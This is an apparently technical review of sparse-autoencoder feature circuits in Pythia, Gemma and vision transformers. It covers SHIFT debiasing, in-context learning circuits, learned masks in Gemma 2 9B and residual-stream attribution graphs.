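Gemma Scope offers autoencoders for the residual stream, attention and MLP in each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Marks and colleagues used the ones with 16,384 features. Several of these were available at each site, differing mainly in how many features are active at once, and they chose the one with the number closest to 100. In total, they used 78 autoencoders with about 1.3 million features. They did not use an embedding autoencoder because the available ones were small and experimental.

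Gemma Scope's attention and MLP autoencoders take their inputs from slightly different places than the Pythia ones. The attention autoencoders take the vector before the output projection, so a reader can trace an attention feature in a Gemma circuit to the heads that produce it, which isn't possible with the Pythia autoencoders. The MLP autoencoders take the MLP's output after the normalisation step that follows it.

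The larger model needs larger circuits. On the agreement tasks, about 500 nodes explain most of its performance, while roughly 50,000 neurons are needed to explain half. As in Pythia, removing the circuit from the model requires removing only a few nodes, compared with thousands of neurons. The errors of the residual-stream autoencoders also matter more than those of the attention and MLP autoencoders, as they do in Pythia.

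For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues again chose a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.21, which has 223 nodes in Gemma. It contains the same two pathways, plus features they call noun-phrase number trackers, which Pythia's circuit lacks. These features turn on at a plural noun and stay on until the phrase it heads ends, except on a singular phrase embedded within it. In "The girls that the teacher sees", such a feature would be active at most positions between "girls" and the missing main verb, so the subject's number stays available to the model throughout. The trackers promote the matching verb form at each position, most strongly at the end of the phrase.

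The trackers are the most informative new features in the circuit, and the paper's summary lists them as residual features of layers 11 to 18. A tracker at "sees" carries information about a word several positions back, so attention must have brought it there, but the summary lists no attention features in this group. The attention nodes responsible may be in another group, or their individual effects may be too small to pass the threshold. Searching all components therefore does not guarantee finding the attention features that wrote each residual feature.

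Some features in Gemma's dictionaries respond only, or almost only, to the beginning-of-sequence token. These features can have large effects on the output, but nobody could tell what they represent. Marks and colleagues left them out when they labelled features and when they edited the model.

### Attention features for counting upwards

The paper's clearest case for attention dictionaries comes from a behaviour that nobody selected in advance. Marks and colleagues grouped many text samples by what happens inside Pythia-70M when it predicts the next token. They then built a circuit for each group, and so obtained thousands of circuits without writing any sentence pairs.

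One group consists of sequences that count upwards, such as "Chapter 1 … Chapter 2 … Chapter 3 … Chapter". The most active residual feature in layer 5, near the output, turns a "3" into a "4" in lists where the same word precedes each number. From the residual stream alone, this would look like a single memorised fact about 3 and 4.

The attention features show how the model arrives at it. Some features in layer 3 handle succession in general, raising many different numbers and letters by one. Other features perform a narrow kind of induction. When a word that came before a "3" earlier in the text recurs, they bring the "3" forward. The specific feature in layer 5 combines succession and induction. Earlier researchers had studied both by analysing individual attention heads on data they had assembled for the purpose, so there was independent reason to expect them.

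Another group, in which the model predicts "to", also involves two mechanisms. One responds to words that "to" can directly follow, as in "They were excited to". The other responds to objects that can come before "to", as in "They asked us to". The two mechanisms reach the output in layer 5 without fully merging.

Marks and colleagues call evaluating these circuits an open problem and rely on inspection. The counting example therefore shows what attention features can contribute to an explanation, but not how often they do so.

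### Removing gender from a classifier

The paper also uses circuits to edit classifiers. Its method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), finds the circuit behind a classifier's decisions, has a person inspect the circuit's features, and sets to zero those that should be irrelevant to the task. One can then retrain the classifier's final layer on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested it on short professional biographies, in a setting designed to be as misleading as possible. The training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly by learning gender instead of profession. Its input was the averaged residual stream after layer 4 of Pythia-70M or layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in both professions.

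A person judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit irrelevant to the profession, and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. The table gives accuracies in percent on the balanced test data. A gender accuracy of 50 is chance level, and the worst group is the combination of gender and profession, out of four, on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Accuracy on | Original classifier | Random features removed | SHIFT | SHIFT with retraining | Trained on balanced data |
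|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: profession | 61.9 | 61.8 | 88.5 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| Pythia: gender | 87.4 | 87.5 | 54.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 |
| Pythia: worst group | 24.4 | 24.4 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemma: profession | 67.7 | 67.3 | 76.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Gemma: gender | 81.9 | 82.3 | 51.5 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| Gemma: worst group | 18.2 | 18.0 | 50.0 | 92.9 | 93.1 |

After retraining, the edited classifiers come close to ones trained on balanced data, although nobody used examples of male nurses or female professors to correct them. In Gemma, the removal alone raised accuracy on the profession only from 67.7% to 76.0%, and retraining then raised it to 95.0% without making the classifier rely on gender again. The same approach failed with neurons because people couldn't tell what they represented. Even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose the 55 Pythia neurons most responsible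 for gender, removing them raised accuracy on the worst group only to 41.5%, since those neurons also helped to recognise the profession.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" doesn't report how many features the researchers removed at each site. They removed, for example, an attention output feature in layer 3 that responds to words about women and promotes "husband" and "née". They kept a residual feature from layer 2 that responds to "RN" and "nurse".

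It isn't clear that this application needed attention and MLP features. The classifier reads only the residual stream at one layer, so gender can influence it only through that vector. Removing the gender features from a single residual dictionary at that layer would in principle block all of this influence, whereas removing an attention feature blocks only what attention writes at that feature's layer. The residual approach would work as well if its one dictionary separated gender from profession as cleanly as the 19 dictionaries did together. Marks and colleagues didn't try it, and the residual dictionaries' large errors on Pythia give some reason to doubt it would work, because gender information in the error would survive the edit.

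### In-context learning in Gemma-1 2B

The agreement tasks are narrow, and Pythia-70M is tiny. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a broader ability, learning a task from examples in the prompt. For example, given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model should continue with "slow". They studied 23 such tasks, including antonyms, translation, verb forms and country capitals, in Gemma-1 2B, an earlier Google model with 18 layers.

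They kept all three sites but replaced the autoencoders on MLP outputs with transcoders. Training the 54 networks took a week in total, at about three hours each on four of Google's TPU chips. Training only those for the residual stream would have taken a third of that time, a little over two days.

The original procedure needed changes to work on these prompts. Kharlapenko and colleagues grouped token positions by role (such as input words, arrows and output words) and gave each feature one node per role. They also scored nodes on all the pairs in a prompt except the first, because when they scored only the last pair, mechanisms that copy from the repetitive prompt obscured the ones that solve the task. Finally, they ablated nodes by setting them to zero instead of their average.

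The circuits cover only layers 10 to 17, where 500 nodes give an average faithfulness of 0.6. Ablating only in layers 11 and 12 leaves the rest of the model intact, so 10 to 60 nodes are enough for the same score. Disabling a task took several hundred features, compared with only tens for the agreement tasks, so the behaviour is more spread out or more redundant. The circuits are still fairly specific, because ablating the most important nodes for one task mostly left other tasks intact, except closely related ones such as translation into different languages.

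Two kinds of features stand out in these circuits. Task-detection features detect that an example of a task has just been completed, and 97% of their total activation falls on output words such as "cold". Task-execution features prepare the next answer, and 90% of their activation falls on the arrows. In ordinary text, the execution feature for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Adding either kind of feature to the residual stream makes the model perform the task without any examples. Detection features work best in layer 11 and execution features in layer 12.

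In these circuits, detection features connect to execution features through attention-output and transcoder nodes. For antonyms, Kharlapenko and colleagues show one attention feature that links a detection feature on the output words to residual and transcoder execution features on the arrows. To test the connection, they removed each task's strongest detection feature while holding the attention patterns fixed, and measured how much the matching execution feature's activation fell. It fell substantially for most tasks, but the effect was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning a verb into its "-ing" form.

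This experiment is weaker evidence about the sublayers than the circuit diagram suggests. It measures how intervening on one residual feature affects another at a different position, so attention must connect them. Because the attention patterns were fixed, the effect must come from what the heads copied, not from where they attended. A study using only residual-stream autoencoders could have run the same experiment and reached the same conclusion. Kharlapenko and colleagues relied on estimated edge scores to place particular attention and transcoder features on the path and, like Marks and colleagues before them, did not verify those scores by ablating the edges. They also do not report faithfulness for circuits restricted to one site.

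Those estimates are weakest for the sublayers. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared the estimated effects of nodes with effects measured by real ablations and found poor agreement at all sites in the first six layers. For attention outputs and transcoders, agreement became adequate only in the last third of the model, which begins at about layer 12, where detection gives way to execution. They suggest that the cause may be the quality of their autoencoders, the difficulty of the tasks or the pooling of token positions. Their approximation may also be part of the cause. They scored nodes by attribution patching with a single gradient, which takes less compute than the average over ten gradients that Marks and colleagues used.

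## A few residual autoencoders in Gemma 2 9B

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* applies feature circuits to a model several times larger than Gemma 2 2B, using far fewer autoencoders. Diego Caples, Jatin Nainani, Callum McDougall and a co-author with the username rrenaud posted it on LessWrong in January 2025, as an interim report on work begun at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They use four residual autoencoders, spaced about ten layers apart, and none on attention or MLP outputs. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so about nine in ten have no autoencoder.

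Their circuits also have no error nodes and no edges. The diagrams in the post show arrows between features, and a commenter asked where these came from. The authors replied that the method finds only a set of features at each chosen layer, and that the arrows show the direction in which attention moves information. Each circuit is therefore a list of nodes, and readers have to infer how one leads to the next.

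### What the saving consists of

Caples and colleagues first object to the size of a full set of autoencoders. With three per layer, an 80-layer model such as Llama 70B needs 240, and together the autoencoders usually have more parameters than the model itself. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so an autoencoder with 16,384 features has about 117 million parameters. Three of these in each of the 42 layers would have roughly 15 billion parameters in total, compared with the model's nine billion, while four autoencoders have less than half a billion.

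This saving comes from leaving out the attention and MLP autoencoders, which reduces 126 dictionaries to 42, and from skipping layers, which reduces 42 to 4. Only the residual stream makes skipping layers possible, because the stream after layer 20 still contains most of what layers 11 to 19 wrote, whereas an attention autoencoder at layer 20 receives only that layer's attention output.

Nobody had to train new autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B, however, because *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) had already released them for every layer and sublayer. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* has since done the same for the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, with three sites per layer and transcoders. Having to train the autoencoders is still a reason to use fewer of them in models without such a collection. In models that have one, the remaining reason is the memory and computation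 needed to run and score all the autoencoders.

### Whether error nodes reward bad autoencoders

Their second reason is the bottleneck argument that later layers depend on earlier ones only through the residual stream. Their third is that error nodes create a bad incentive. Caples and colleagues object that when an autoencoder's error is added back, it passes on the original activation unchanged, even if its dictionary is poor.

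Suppose a behaviour depends on ten equally important pieces of information at one point in the residual stream. Dictionary A has a feature for each of them, while dictionary B has features for only four and leaves the other six in its error. To reach a faithfulness of 0.8, a circuit needs eight features from A but only three nodes from B, namely two features and the error node, which supplies 0.6. B's circuit is smaller because B's features capture less of the information. A dictionary that reconstructed nothing would reach a faithfulness of 1 with only its error node. Excluding error nodes makes the comparison favour A, as it should, because A still reaches 0.8 with eight features and B can't exceed 0.4.

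This is a sound objection to ranking circuits by faithfulness per node, but a test that Marks and colleagues already use would reveal the problem with B. Ablating B's four features while leaving its error in place preserves 0.6 of the behaviour, while the same test on A preserves none. Marks and colleagues' agreement circuits for Pythia-70M passed this test.

Two later papers suggest that the incentive is weaker in practice than in the example. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow error nodes and compare Gemma 2 2B autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. Wider autoencoders usually reconstruct better, so by this argument they should need larger circuits, but Arora and colleagues found that width made no significant difference. This evidence is indirect, because wider autoencoders also split features into more specific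 ones, which separately changes the node count.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, come closer to a direct test. They put a residual autoencoder after each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, computed the reconstruction errors on the intact input, and held them fixed while ablating features. The errors were large, containing between 6% of the variance at the first layer and 53% at layer 22 on the task prompts. Even so, ablating the features that recurred across examples of two-digit addition removed all of the model's accuracy on that task. The same procedure removed 55 to 72% of its accuracy on three multiple-choice tasks. Any information about the answers in the errors was still available to the model, but it was not enough to maintain accuracy.

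Dropping the errors also hurts performance, and the loss grows with the number of autoencoders. If each one kept 90% of the correct answer's lead and the losses multiplied, four in a row would keep 66% and 42 would keep about 1%. Real losses may not multiply this way, but Caples and colleagues say that using many autoencoders together nearly destroys the model's performance. They can do without error nodes largely because they skip layers.

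### A learned mask in place of a threshold

The other innovation in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* is the way it chooses features. Marks and colleagues score each feature separately and keep those above a threshold. Caples and colleagues instead train a mask over all the features at once, by a technique called continuous sparsification. In outline, each feature i at each token position gets a trainable number sᵢ, which sets a mask value zᵢ between 0 and 1:

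zᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β sᵢ))

The model then runs with a mixture of the feature's real activation fᵢ and its average f̄ᵢ at that position over the data:

zᵢ fᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) f̄ᵢ

Training adjusts the sᵢ by gradient descent to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the circuit's lead for the right answer and the full model's. The second, λ Σᵢ zᵢ, penalises every feature the circuit keeps, so a larger λ gives a smaller circuit. During training β rises, which turns the soft mask into a binary one. A feature with sᵢ = 0.5 has a mask value of 0.62 when β is 1 and over 0.999 when β is 20, while one with sᵢ = −0.5 goes from 0.38 to almost zero.

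The difference between learned masks and thresholding matters when features depend on each other. Suppose that feature A at the first autoencoder has an effect of 1.0, all of which passes through five features at the second, each with an effect of 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 keeps A and discards the five. A's information then stops at the second autoencoder, so A does nothing in the circuit. With a learned mask, keeping A improves the circuit only if the mask also keeps some of the five. Caples and colleagues suspect that features like A explain the weaker results of integrated gradients, but they had tested this only in a toy model. The problem should be especially common in residual autoencoders without error nodes, since all of a feature's information must pass through the next autoencoder.

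*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) had already used learned masks to select edges between a transformer's components, for a similar reason: first-order scores ignore how the presence of one edge affects the importance of another. A commenter pointed out this precedent, which means the new part is applying masks to autoencoder features. Another asked why masks did so well here, when an earlier study had found a similar method no better than its competitors. The authors answered that the earlier study measured overlap with circuits found by hand instead of faithfulness, and that autoencoder features might behave differently from whole components. Testing the mask on neurons would have helped to separate these two explanations, but they had not yet done so.

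A third commenter compared the mask to lasso regression, a statistical method that penalises the number and size of a model's coefficients. Lasso tends to keep one variable from a strongly interacting group and drop the others, or to miss the whole group if its members matter only in combination. If the mask does the same, a feature's absence from the circuit is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it.

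### Agreement and Python errors

All the experiments use the same four autoencoders and compare the mask with integrated gradients, so they measure the effect of the mask but not of the autoencoders' placement. No experiment tests the claim that widely spaced residual autoencoders give cleaner circuits than a full set. The poor scores of integrated gradients also don't show how the method of Marks and colleagues would have done on these tasks, because that method includes the sublayers and the error nodes as well.

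| Task | What the model has to predict | Mask against integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary key | The value stored under a name, or an error if the name is missing | Mask far better; integrated gradients recovers less than half the performance |
| List index | The item at a given place in a list, or an error if the list is too short | Mask more faithful at any given size |
| Agreement across a relative clause | A singular or plural verb | Similar, with somewhat smaller circuits from the mask |
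| IOI | The name that is not repeated | Mask better, but the circuits are large |

The first two tasks involve the output of short Python programs, where the next token is "Traceback" if there is an error. Caples and colleagues chose them because models of about two billion parameters cannot do them, so researchers could not study them with a method limited to smaller models. For one of their tasks, the mask yields a circuit with 95% faithfulness and fewer than 20 features in total, or fewer than five per autoencoder.

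This number depends on what counts as the task. Because the ablation replaces a feature by its average at the same position of the template, the circuit needs only features that vary between examples. In reply to a question about this, the authors explain that a feature for "this is Python" is always active and so never has to be in the circuit, whereas setting features to zero would require including it. The circuit thus explains why the model gives one answer and not the other on a Python prompt, but leaves out how it knows what kind of answer to give. (A later user of the code also reported a bug in the running averages, which gives recent examples too much weight. The averages come out right in expectation but noisier than they should be, and the user did not know how much this affected the results.)

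Circuit sizes are also hard to compare across papers. The agreement circuit that Caples and colleagues examine most closely has 55 nodes, while Marks and colleagues needed about 500 for agreement in Gemma 2 2B. But the 55 nodes come from four dictionaries and the 500 from 78, which is about 14 nodes per dictionary against about 6. The models, methods and treatment of errors also differ, so we can conclude little from the comparison, except that a total of 55 is not evidence of a simpler description at each layer.

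To check that the model really uses these 55 features, Caples and colleagues drew five random subsets of 14, ablated each from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the leads for the correct verb. The two leads were often close. Ablating all 55 features in the full model reduced the lead to zero, which is chance level between the two verbs. These results are good evidence that the circuit contains most of what the model needs. However, the test is more lenient than that of Wang and colleagues, who found their largest discrepancy by searching for the worst subset. Five random draws are unlikely to find such a subset.

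The mask is no better than integrated gradients on completeness. Both get close to zero, and integrated gradients sometimes gets slightly closer. This is expected if the mask leaves out redundant features, as the comparison with lasso suggests. Such features add little to a circuit that already has their equivalents, but the model can still use them when the circuit is removed.

The masks are stable across values of λ. Caples and colleagues trained ten masks, each with a different value, and the features in the smaller circuits nearly always reappeared in the larger ones. Choosing a different set of layers might still have led to a different account of how the model does the task.

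### A prompt that fools the model

The dictionary-key circuit led to a prediction about the model's behaviour. A typical prompt defines a dictionary of ages, such as Isabella 19 and Ethan 18, and then looks up the age stored under one name. According to Caples and colleagues, the circuit relies heavily on features that detect repeated tokens. The model gives a value if the requested name has occurred before and predicts an error otherwise. But these features respond to any repetition, even if the earlier occurrence was not a dictionary key.

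So they swapped the keys and values, making the ages the keys and the names the values, but left the lookup of "Ethan" unchanged. Python would raise an error, because "Ethan" is no longer a key. The model gave 66% probability to "1", the first digit of an age, and only 8% to "Traceback", which ranked fourth. On the original prompt, where "1" is correct, it gave "1" 95% probability.

This is the best result in the post for residual features. Four residual dictionaries were enough to find a weakness in a large model and write a prompt that exploits it, without any attention or MLP features and without needing to know which attention heads detect the repetition.

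The explanation is less certain than the prediction, because a model that looked up the number next to "Ethan", whichever came first, would make the same mistake. The digit doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since all five ages in the altered prompt begin with 1. A stricter test would repeat the name somewhere that has no number attached, or ablate the repetition features on the altered prompt and check whether "Traceback" becomes the top prediction.

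The probabilities also suggest that the model distinguishes keys from values. On the original prompt, "Traceback" was not among the top three tokens, the third of which had a probability of 0.28%. Exchanging keys and values thus made an error at least 28 times as likely, even though the name was repeated in both prompts. Some computation in the model therefore responds to the exchange, or at least to the oddity of the dictionary. If that computation happens between two of the four autoencoders, the circuit cannot show it.

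### Names at every autoencoder

Caples and colleagues chose IOI as a stress test because the mechanism that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small depends on attention, and a residual-only method was not expected to do well on it. The mask again found smaller and more faithful circuits than integrated gradients, but these circuits still needed a great many features, including many for individual names.

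These circuits have many features because each name needs a pass-through feature at every autoencoder. A feature also counts as a separate node at each token position. With 20 names, each of which can come first or second in the sentence, an autoencoder may need 40 nodes before any attention head has copied a name to the end. Caples and colleagues say that the number of features makes these circuits difficult to analyse.

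Li and Subramani had the same problem with Gemma 2 2B. They built a separate circuit for each of 1,000 IOI sentences from the highest-scoring 10% of features, then looked for features that appeared in at least half of these circuits. These recurring features made up 22% of the average circuit. When they used whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes instead, recurring nodes made up at least 91% of the average circuit on every task. Ablating the 256 recurring features left the model's accuracy on IOI at 100%. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name vary between sentences.

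They support the second half of this conclusion by ablating each sentence's own features, which lowered the log probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats (units of the natural logarithm). But this removes between 1,000 and 3,000 features at a time. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess gives each token a log probability of −12.5. After the ablation, the correct name was therefore at best about as likely as a random token. If the ablation had removed only the information about which name was repeated, the model would still have given the two names in the sentence higher probabilities than other tokens, so the ablation must have done wider damage.

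One head can copy any name, so a list of heads stays short, while a list of name features grows with the number of names. Autoencoders on attention outputs might not shorten the feature list, because the features for what a head writes may be just as specific to a name. However, an all-component circuit could add a node for the copying step in IOI.

As a remedy, Caples and colleagues propose "layer output buffer" autoencoders. If a is the stream after layer 10 and b the stream after layer 20, one would train the autoencoder on b − a, the sum of everything the ten layers in between wrote. A name that passes through unchanged cancels out and needs no feature there. About four dictionaries would still cover the whole model. However, b − a is not a bottleneck, because later layers read all of b, including the part that came from a. It also adds together the outputs of ten attention layers and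 ten MLPs, so a feature would show that something new appeared but not which kind of sublayer produced it.

### The missing comparison of placements

The most persistent criticism in the comments was that the post did not compare its few residual autoencoders with a finer set. The authors agreed and said they had planned to vary the number and location of the autoencoders, but did not yet know how best to choose them. The same commenter feared that skipping layers would lose important intermediate features, and preferred something like crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers together, so that a persistent feature needs only one entry. The authors acknowledged this risk, but maintained that it is useful to know the representations at a few bottlenecks and how they change from one to the next.

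Neither these authors nor others seem to have published such a sweep since. The closest comparison is by Arora and colleagues, who test autoencoders at different sites in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the four agreement tasks of Marks and colleagues. They use 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. They plot how faithfulness and completeness change with circuit size, separately for autoencoders on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. They mainly study whether neurons can replace autoencoders, and they draw no conclusion about which site is best.

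In any case, its curves would not show whether residual-stream autoencoders are enough, because each circuit uses only one kind of site, whereas an all-component circuit combines all three. Faithfulness also has a different zero point at each site. Suppose the full model's lead for the right verb is 3.0. Ablating the whole residual stream reduces it to 0, but ablating every MLP output leaves 1.2, because attention still works. A circuit with a lead of 2.1 then scores 0.7 if its nodes are residual features and 0.5 if they are MLP features, although the two circuits preserve the behaviour equally well. Changing how features are scored slightly improved the circuits from MLP outputs but did not improve those from the residual stream.

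A fair test would keep the model, the task and the selection method fixed, and measure the raw lead as well as the ratio. It would start with the four residual autoencoders, add more until every layer had one, and only then add attention and MLP autoencoders. Gemma Scope has all the autoencoders needed for Gemma 2 9B. The Python task would be a good first choice because researchers could also check whether the added features show where the model distinguishes a key from a value.

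## Residual autoencoders at every layer: vision transformers and Gemma 2

A graph built with a residual autoencoder after every layer, instead of every tenth, can show in which layer a feature first appears. Jinyeong Kim, Junhyeok Kim and colleagues at Yonsei University built such graphs for image models in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025). A vision transformer cuts an image into about 200 square patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token that belongs to no patch usually collects the information for the final classification.

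The three vision transformers studied were a classifier trained on labelled images (ViT), Meta's DINOv2, which learned from images without labels, and OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The autoencoders keep the k largest feature activations and set the rest to zero, so they need no sparsity penalty. Each leaves less than 15% of the variance unexplained, and training took 12 to 14 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

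Kim and colleagues also labelled 200 features per layer in each model by hand, 6,600 in all. In a blind comparison, they and 16 outside raters found features easier to interpret than single neurons at every layer. Features in the middle layers were the hardest to interpret, and included ones for vanishing points and the narrow space between two objects.

### Choosing features from the output backwards

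A node in these graphs is a feature's activation averaged over all tokens of the image, or a layer's error term. Edges run only between adjacent layers. The metric m is the logit of the class in question minus the mean logit of all classes, and the weight of an edge from u to d is

I(u→d) ≈ ∂m/∂d · ∂d/∂u · (u − u′)

where u′ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. Marks and colleagues use nearly the same formula for edges without intermediate nodes, with a second input in place of the median.

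The search starts at the last layer and keeps the k features with the largest effect on m. In the layer before, it scores each feature by the sum of its edges to the features already chosen, keeps the best k, and continues back to the first layer. The usual alternative ranks a feature by its effect through all features of the next layer. Suppose feature A has an effect of 1.0 through features outside the circuit, and feature B has an effect of 0.6 through features inside it. The backward search ranks B higher, while the usual method ranks A higher even though ablating everything outside the circuit removes A's effect. Caples and colleagues trained their mask to avoid the same problem.

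An edge between two features sums over all pairs of tokens, which is about 40,000 pairs per image. A direct calculation needs a backward pass for each downstream feature at each token. Kim and colleagues instead fix the gradients gⱼ = ∂m/∂dⱼ, add up the weighted activations of d over all tokens j, and differentiate the total once:

Σᵢ Σⱼ gⱼ · ∂dⱼ/∂uᵢ · (uᵢ − uᵢ′) = Σᵢ ∂/∂uᵢ [Σⱼ gⱼ dⱼ] · (uᵢ − uᵢ′)

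This makes the calculation about 200 times faster, so a whole image takes a few seconds on one GPU.

Gradients in vision transformers are also noisy. Kim and colleagues correct them with LibraGrad, an existing method that removes or rescales some of the gradient paths through components such as attention and normalisation. After the correction, the activations times their gradients, plus a bias term, add up exactly to the output. The researchers leave the bias term, which reflects interactions between features, out of their analysis. The correction may also change what an edge means. If it cuts the path through the attention pattern, the edge no longer includes a feature's influence on where heads attend.

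### What the scores measure

Kim and colleagues tested the circuits on 1,500 ImageNet images, and the table gives the results as percentages. Causality is how much ablating a circuit's features in an earlier layer reduces its features in later layers.

| Circuit | Faithfulness (ViT / DINOv2 / CLIP) | Causality (ViT / DINOv2 / CLIP) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 / 27.5 / 27.0 | 35.6 / 33.9 / 31.1 |
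| Features ranked by total effect | 64.9 / 58.9 / 50.7 | 46.9 / 42.2 / 40.3 |
| With backward selection | 74.2 / 64.1 / 52.2 | 48.6 / 43.4 / 43.0 |
| With gradient correction as well | 94.1 / 85.1 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 54.8 / 53.8 |
| Residual neurons, same method | 61.4 / 42.8 / 32.4 | not measured |

Each of these numbers is the area under a curve, not the score of a circuit of one particular size. The curve runs from a circuit without features to one with all of them, through steps such as 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the largest dictionary. How much each step counts depends on how one computes the area. The random neuron circuits score 24.9, 24.7 and 25.0% for faithfulness on the three models, which suggests that circuit size runs along a linear axis. On such an axis, a circuit that recovers nothing with half of the neurons and everything with all of them would score exactly 25%, because the last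 segment contributes 0.5 × (0 + 1)/2.

If that is how Kim and colleagues computed the area, half of every score comes from circuits with more than half of the features. A method could recover nothing with 5% of the features, everything with 10%, and still score 92.5%. The circuits they draw and interpret have three features per layer, from dictionaries that can hold more than 3,000. A faithfulness of 94.1% therefore doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour a circuit of that size preserves.

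The rows are still comparable because they all use the same measure. Gradient correction helps more than backward selection, and features do much better than neurons. Completeness hardly separates the methods. Measured by the same kind of area, ablating the final circuits removes over 99% of performance, but ablating random features already removes 78 to 90%.

The causality scores of about 54% mean that nearly half of the later features' activation survives the ablation on average, compared with about two thirds for random circuits. Kim and colleagues also tested Cross-Layer Attribution, an earlier method for convolutional networks. It selects nodes by their effect on the next layers, without considering the output. Its causality scores of 57.2, 54.8 and 55.1% were as high as theirs or slightly higher, but it scored only 56.3, 41.3 and 36.7% on faithfulness, so strong links between features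 don't guarantee that the features matter for the answer.

### A green apple and a freight car

One of the three-feature circuits explains how ViT recognises a Granny Smith apple. Layers 0 to 5 contain mostly features for the colour green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6 and become features for round fruit by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature appears that responds only to Granny Smiths, and it stays active up to the output.

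Much of this circuit consists of pass-through features. For every pair of adjacent layers, the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction is also in the circuit. The strongest edges usually connect these pairs of similar features, with three exceptions. Between layers 3 and 4, two features seem to combine into one. Their directions have cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with the new feature, and their combination has a similarity of 0.62. Between layers 0 and 1, and between layers 8 and 9, the error term seems to play a large part.

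The last exception matters most because the Granny Smith feature appears at layer 9. This feature plausibly combines the colour and shape features present before that layer, although an uninterpreted vector also supplies part of the input. The graph doesn't show whether attention or the MLP computed the new feature.

The same method can explain a single feature by using its activation as m. For a detector of upward-bulging curves in layer 3, Kim and colleagues found that colour contrasts feed into lines, lines into simpler curves, and both into the final detector. Earlier researchers had found similar steps in InceptionV1, a convolutional network, by inspecting its weights. This agreement is better evidence for the method than a plausible explanation of the single apple example.

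They also used the graphs to reduce ViT's reliance on misleading cues. Photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and the circuit for one such image contains features for graffiti, containers and wheels. For this class and six others, they picked one misleading feature from the circuit of a single image and ablated it. They measured how well the model distinguishes images of the real object from images with only the misleading cue, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, a method that analyses all training images of a class, reached 0.917.

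All seven ablated features are in layer 9. The graph helped to find them, but ablating them required only one residual dictionary.

### What averaging over patches removes

Only attention moves information between tokens, so every term with i ≠ j in the sum over pairs measures an effect of attention, either alone or combined with the MLP's processing of what attention moved. Kim and colleagues add these terms to the i = j terms before differentiating. This makes the method fast, but the result no longer separates information moved between tokens from information kept at the same token. Terms with opposite signs can also cancel.

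The average also hides where a feature is active. An image of a green apple and an image of a red apple on a green cloth could have the same average for "green". The token that collects information for the classification is only one of about 200 terms in the average, although its exchanges with the patches may be decisive. Kim and colleagues mention studying these exchanges as future work and acknowledge that their model captures the roles of attention and the MLPs only indirectly.

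They argue that modelling attention between tokens would make the circuits too large to read. But they both left out the sublayers and averaged over tokens, and they didn't build a version with attention or MLP features. Their results therefore don't show how much of the circuits' simplicity comes from using only the residual stream. Averaging over about 200 tokens per image may account for most of it.

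### Tracing a residual feature to its source

Sublayer dictionaries can help to establish where a residual feature came from without becoming part of a circuit. Laptev and colleagues use them for this purpose in Gemma 2 2B. They take a feature with direction v from the residual dictionary after layer L and compare it with three other dictionaries:

s_R = maxₖ v · rₖ

s_A = maxₖ v · aₖ

s_M = maxₖ v · mₖ

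Here rₖ, aₖ and mₖ are the directions in the dictionaries for the previous layer's residual stream, this layer's attention output and this layer's MLP output. All directions have length one, so each score is the cosine similarity of the best match. Calculating the scores doesn't require any text or running the model.

| Match in the previous residual stream | Match in attention or MLP output | Interpretation |
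|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over |
| High | High | Carried over and changed by a sublayer |
| Low | High | Newly written by a sublayer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained |

In a circuit, s_R is the largest skip part that any earlier feature can contribute to v per unit of activation. The other two scores can be used to suggest names for what the layer added. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own attention autoencoders for every layer to compute s_A, because Gemma Scope's take their input before the output projection, where the vector has 2,048 numbers instead of the residual stream's 2,304.

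The cutoffs between high and low similarity differ by layer, and some cases are debatable. A physics feature in layer 7 has a similarity of 0.82 with an MLP feature about datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its best match in the previous residual stream, a feature about dark matter. Laptev and colleagues count it as carried over and changed, but under a stricter cutoff it would count as new.

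They first checked whether similar features are active together. On web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code, they recorded which of a residual feature's three matches were active whenever that feature was. The similarity scores differed between the resulting groups, as the labels predict, but the largest group consisted of features with no active match. The same feature could also fall into different groups in different contexts, so a fixed label describes at best what it usually does.

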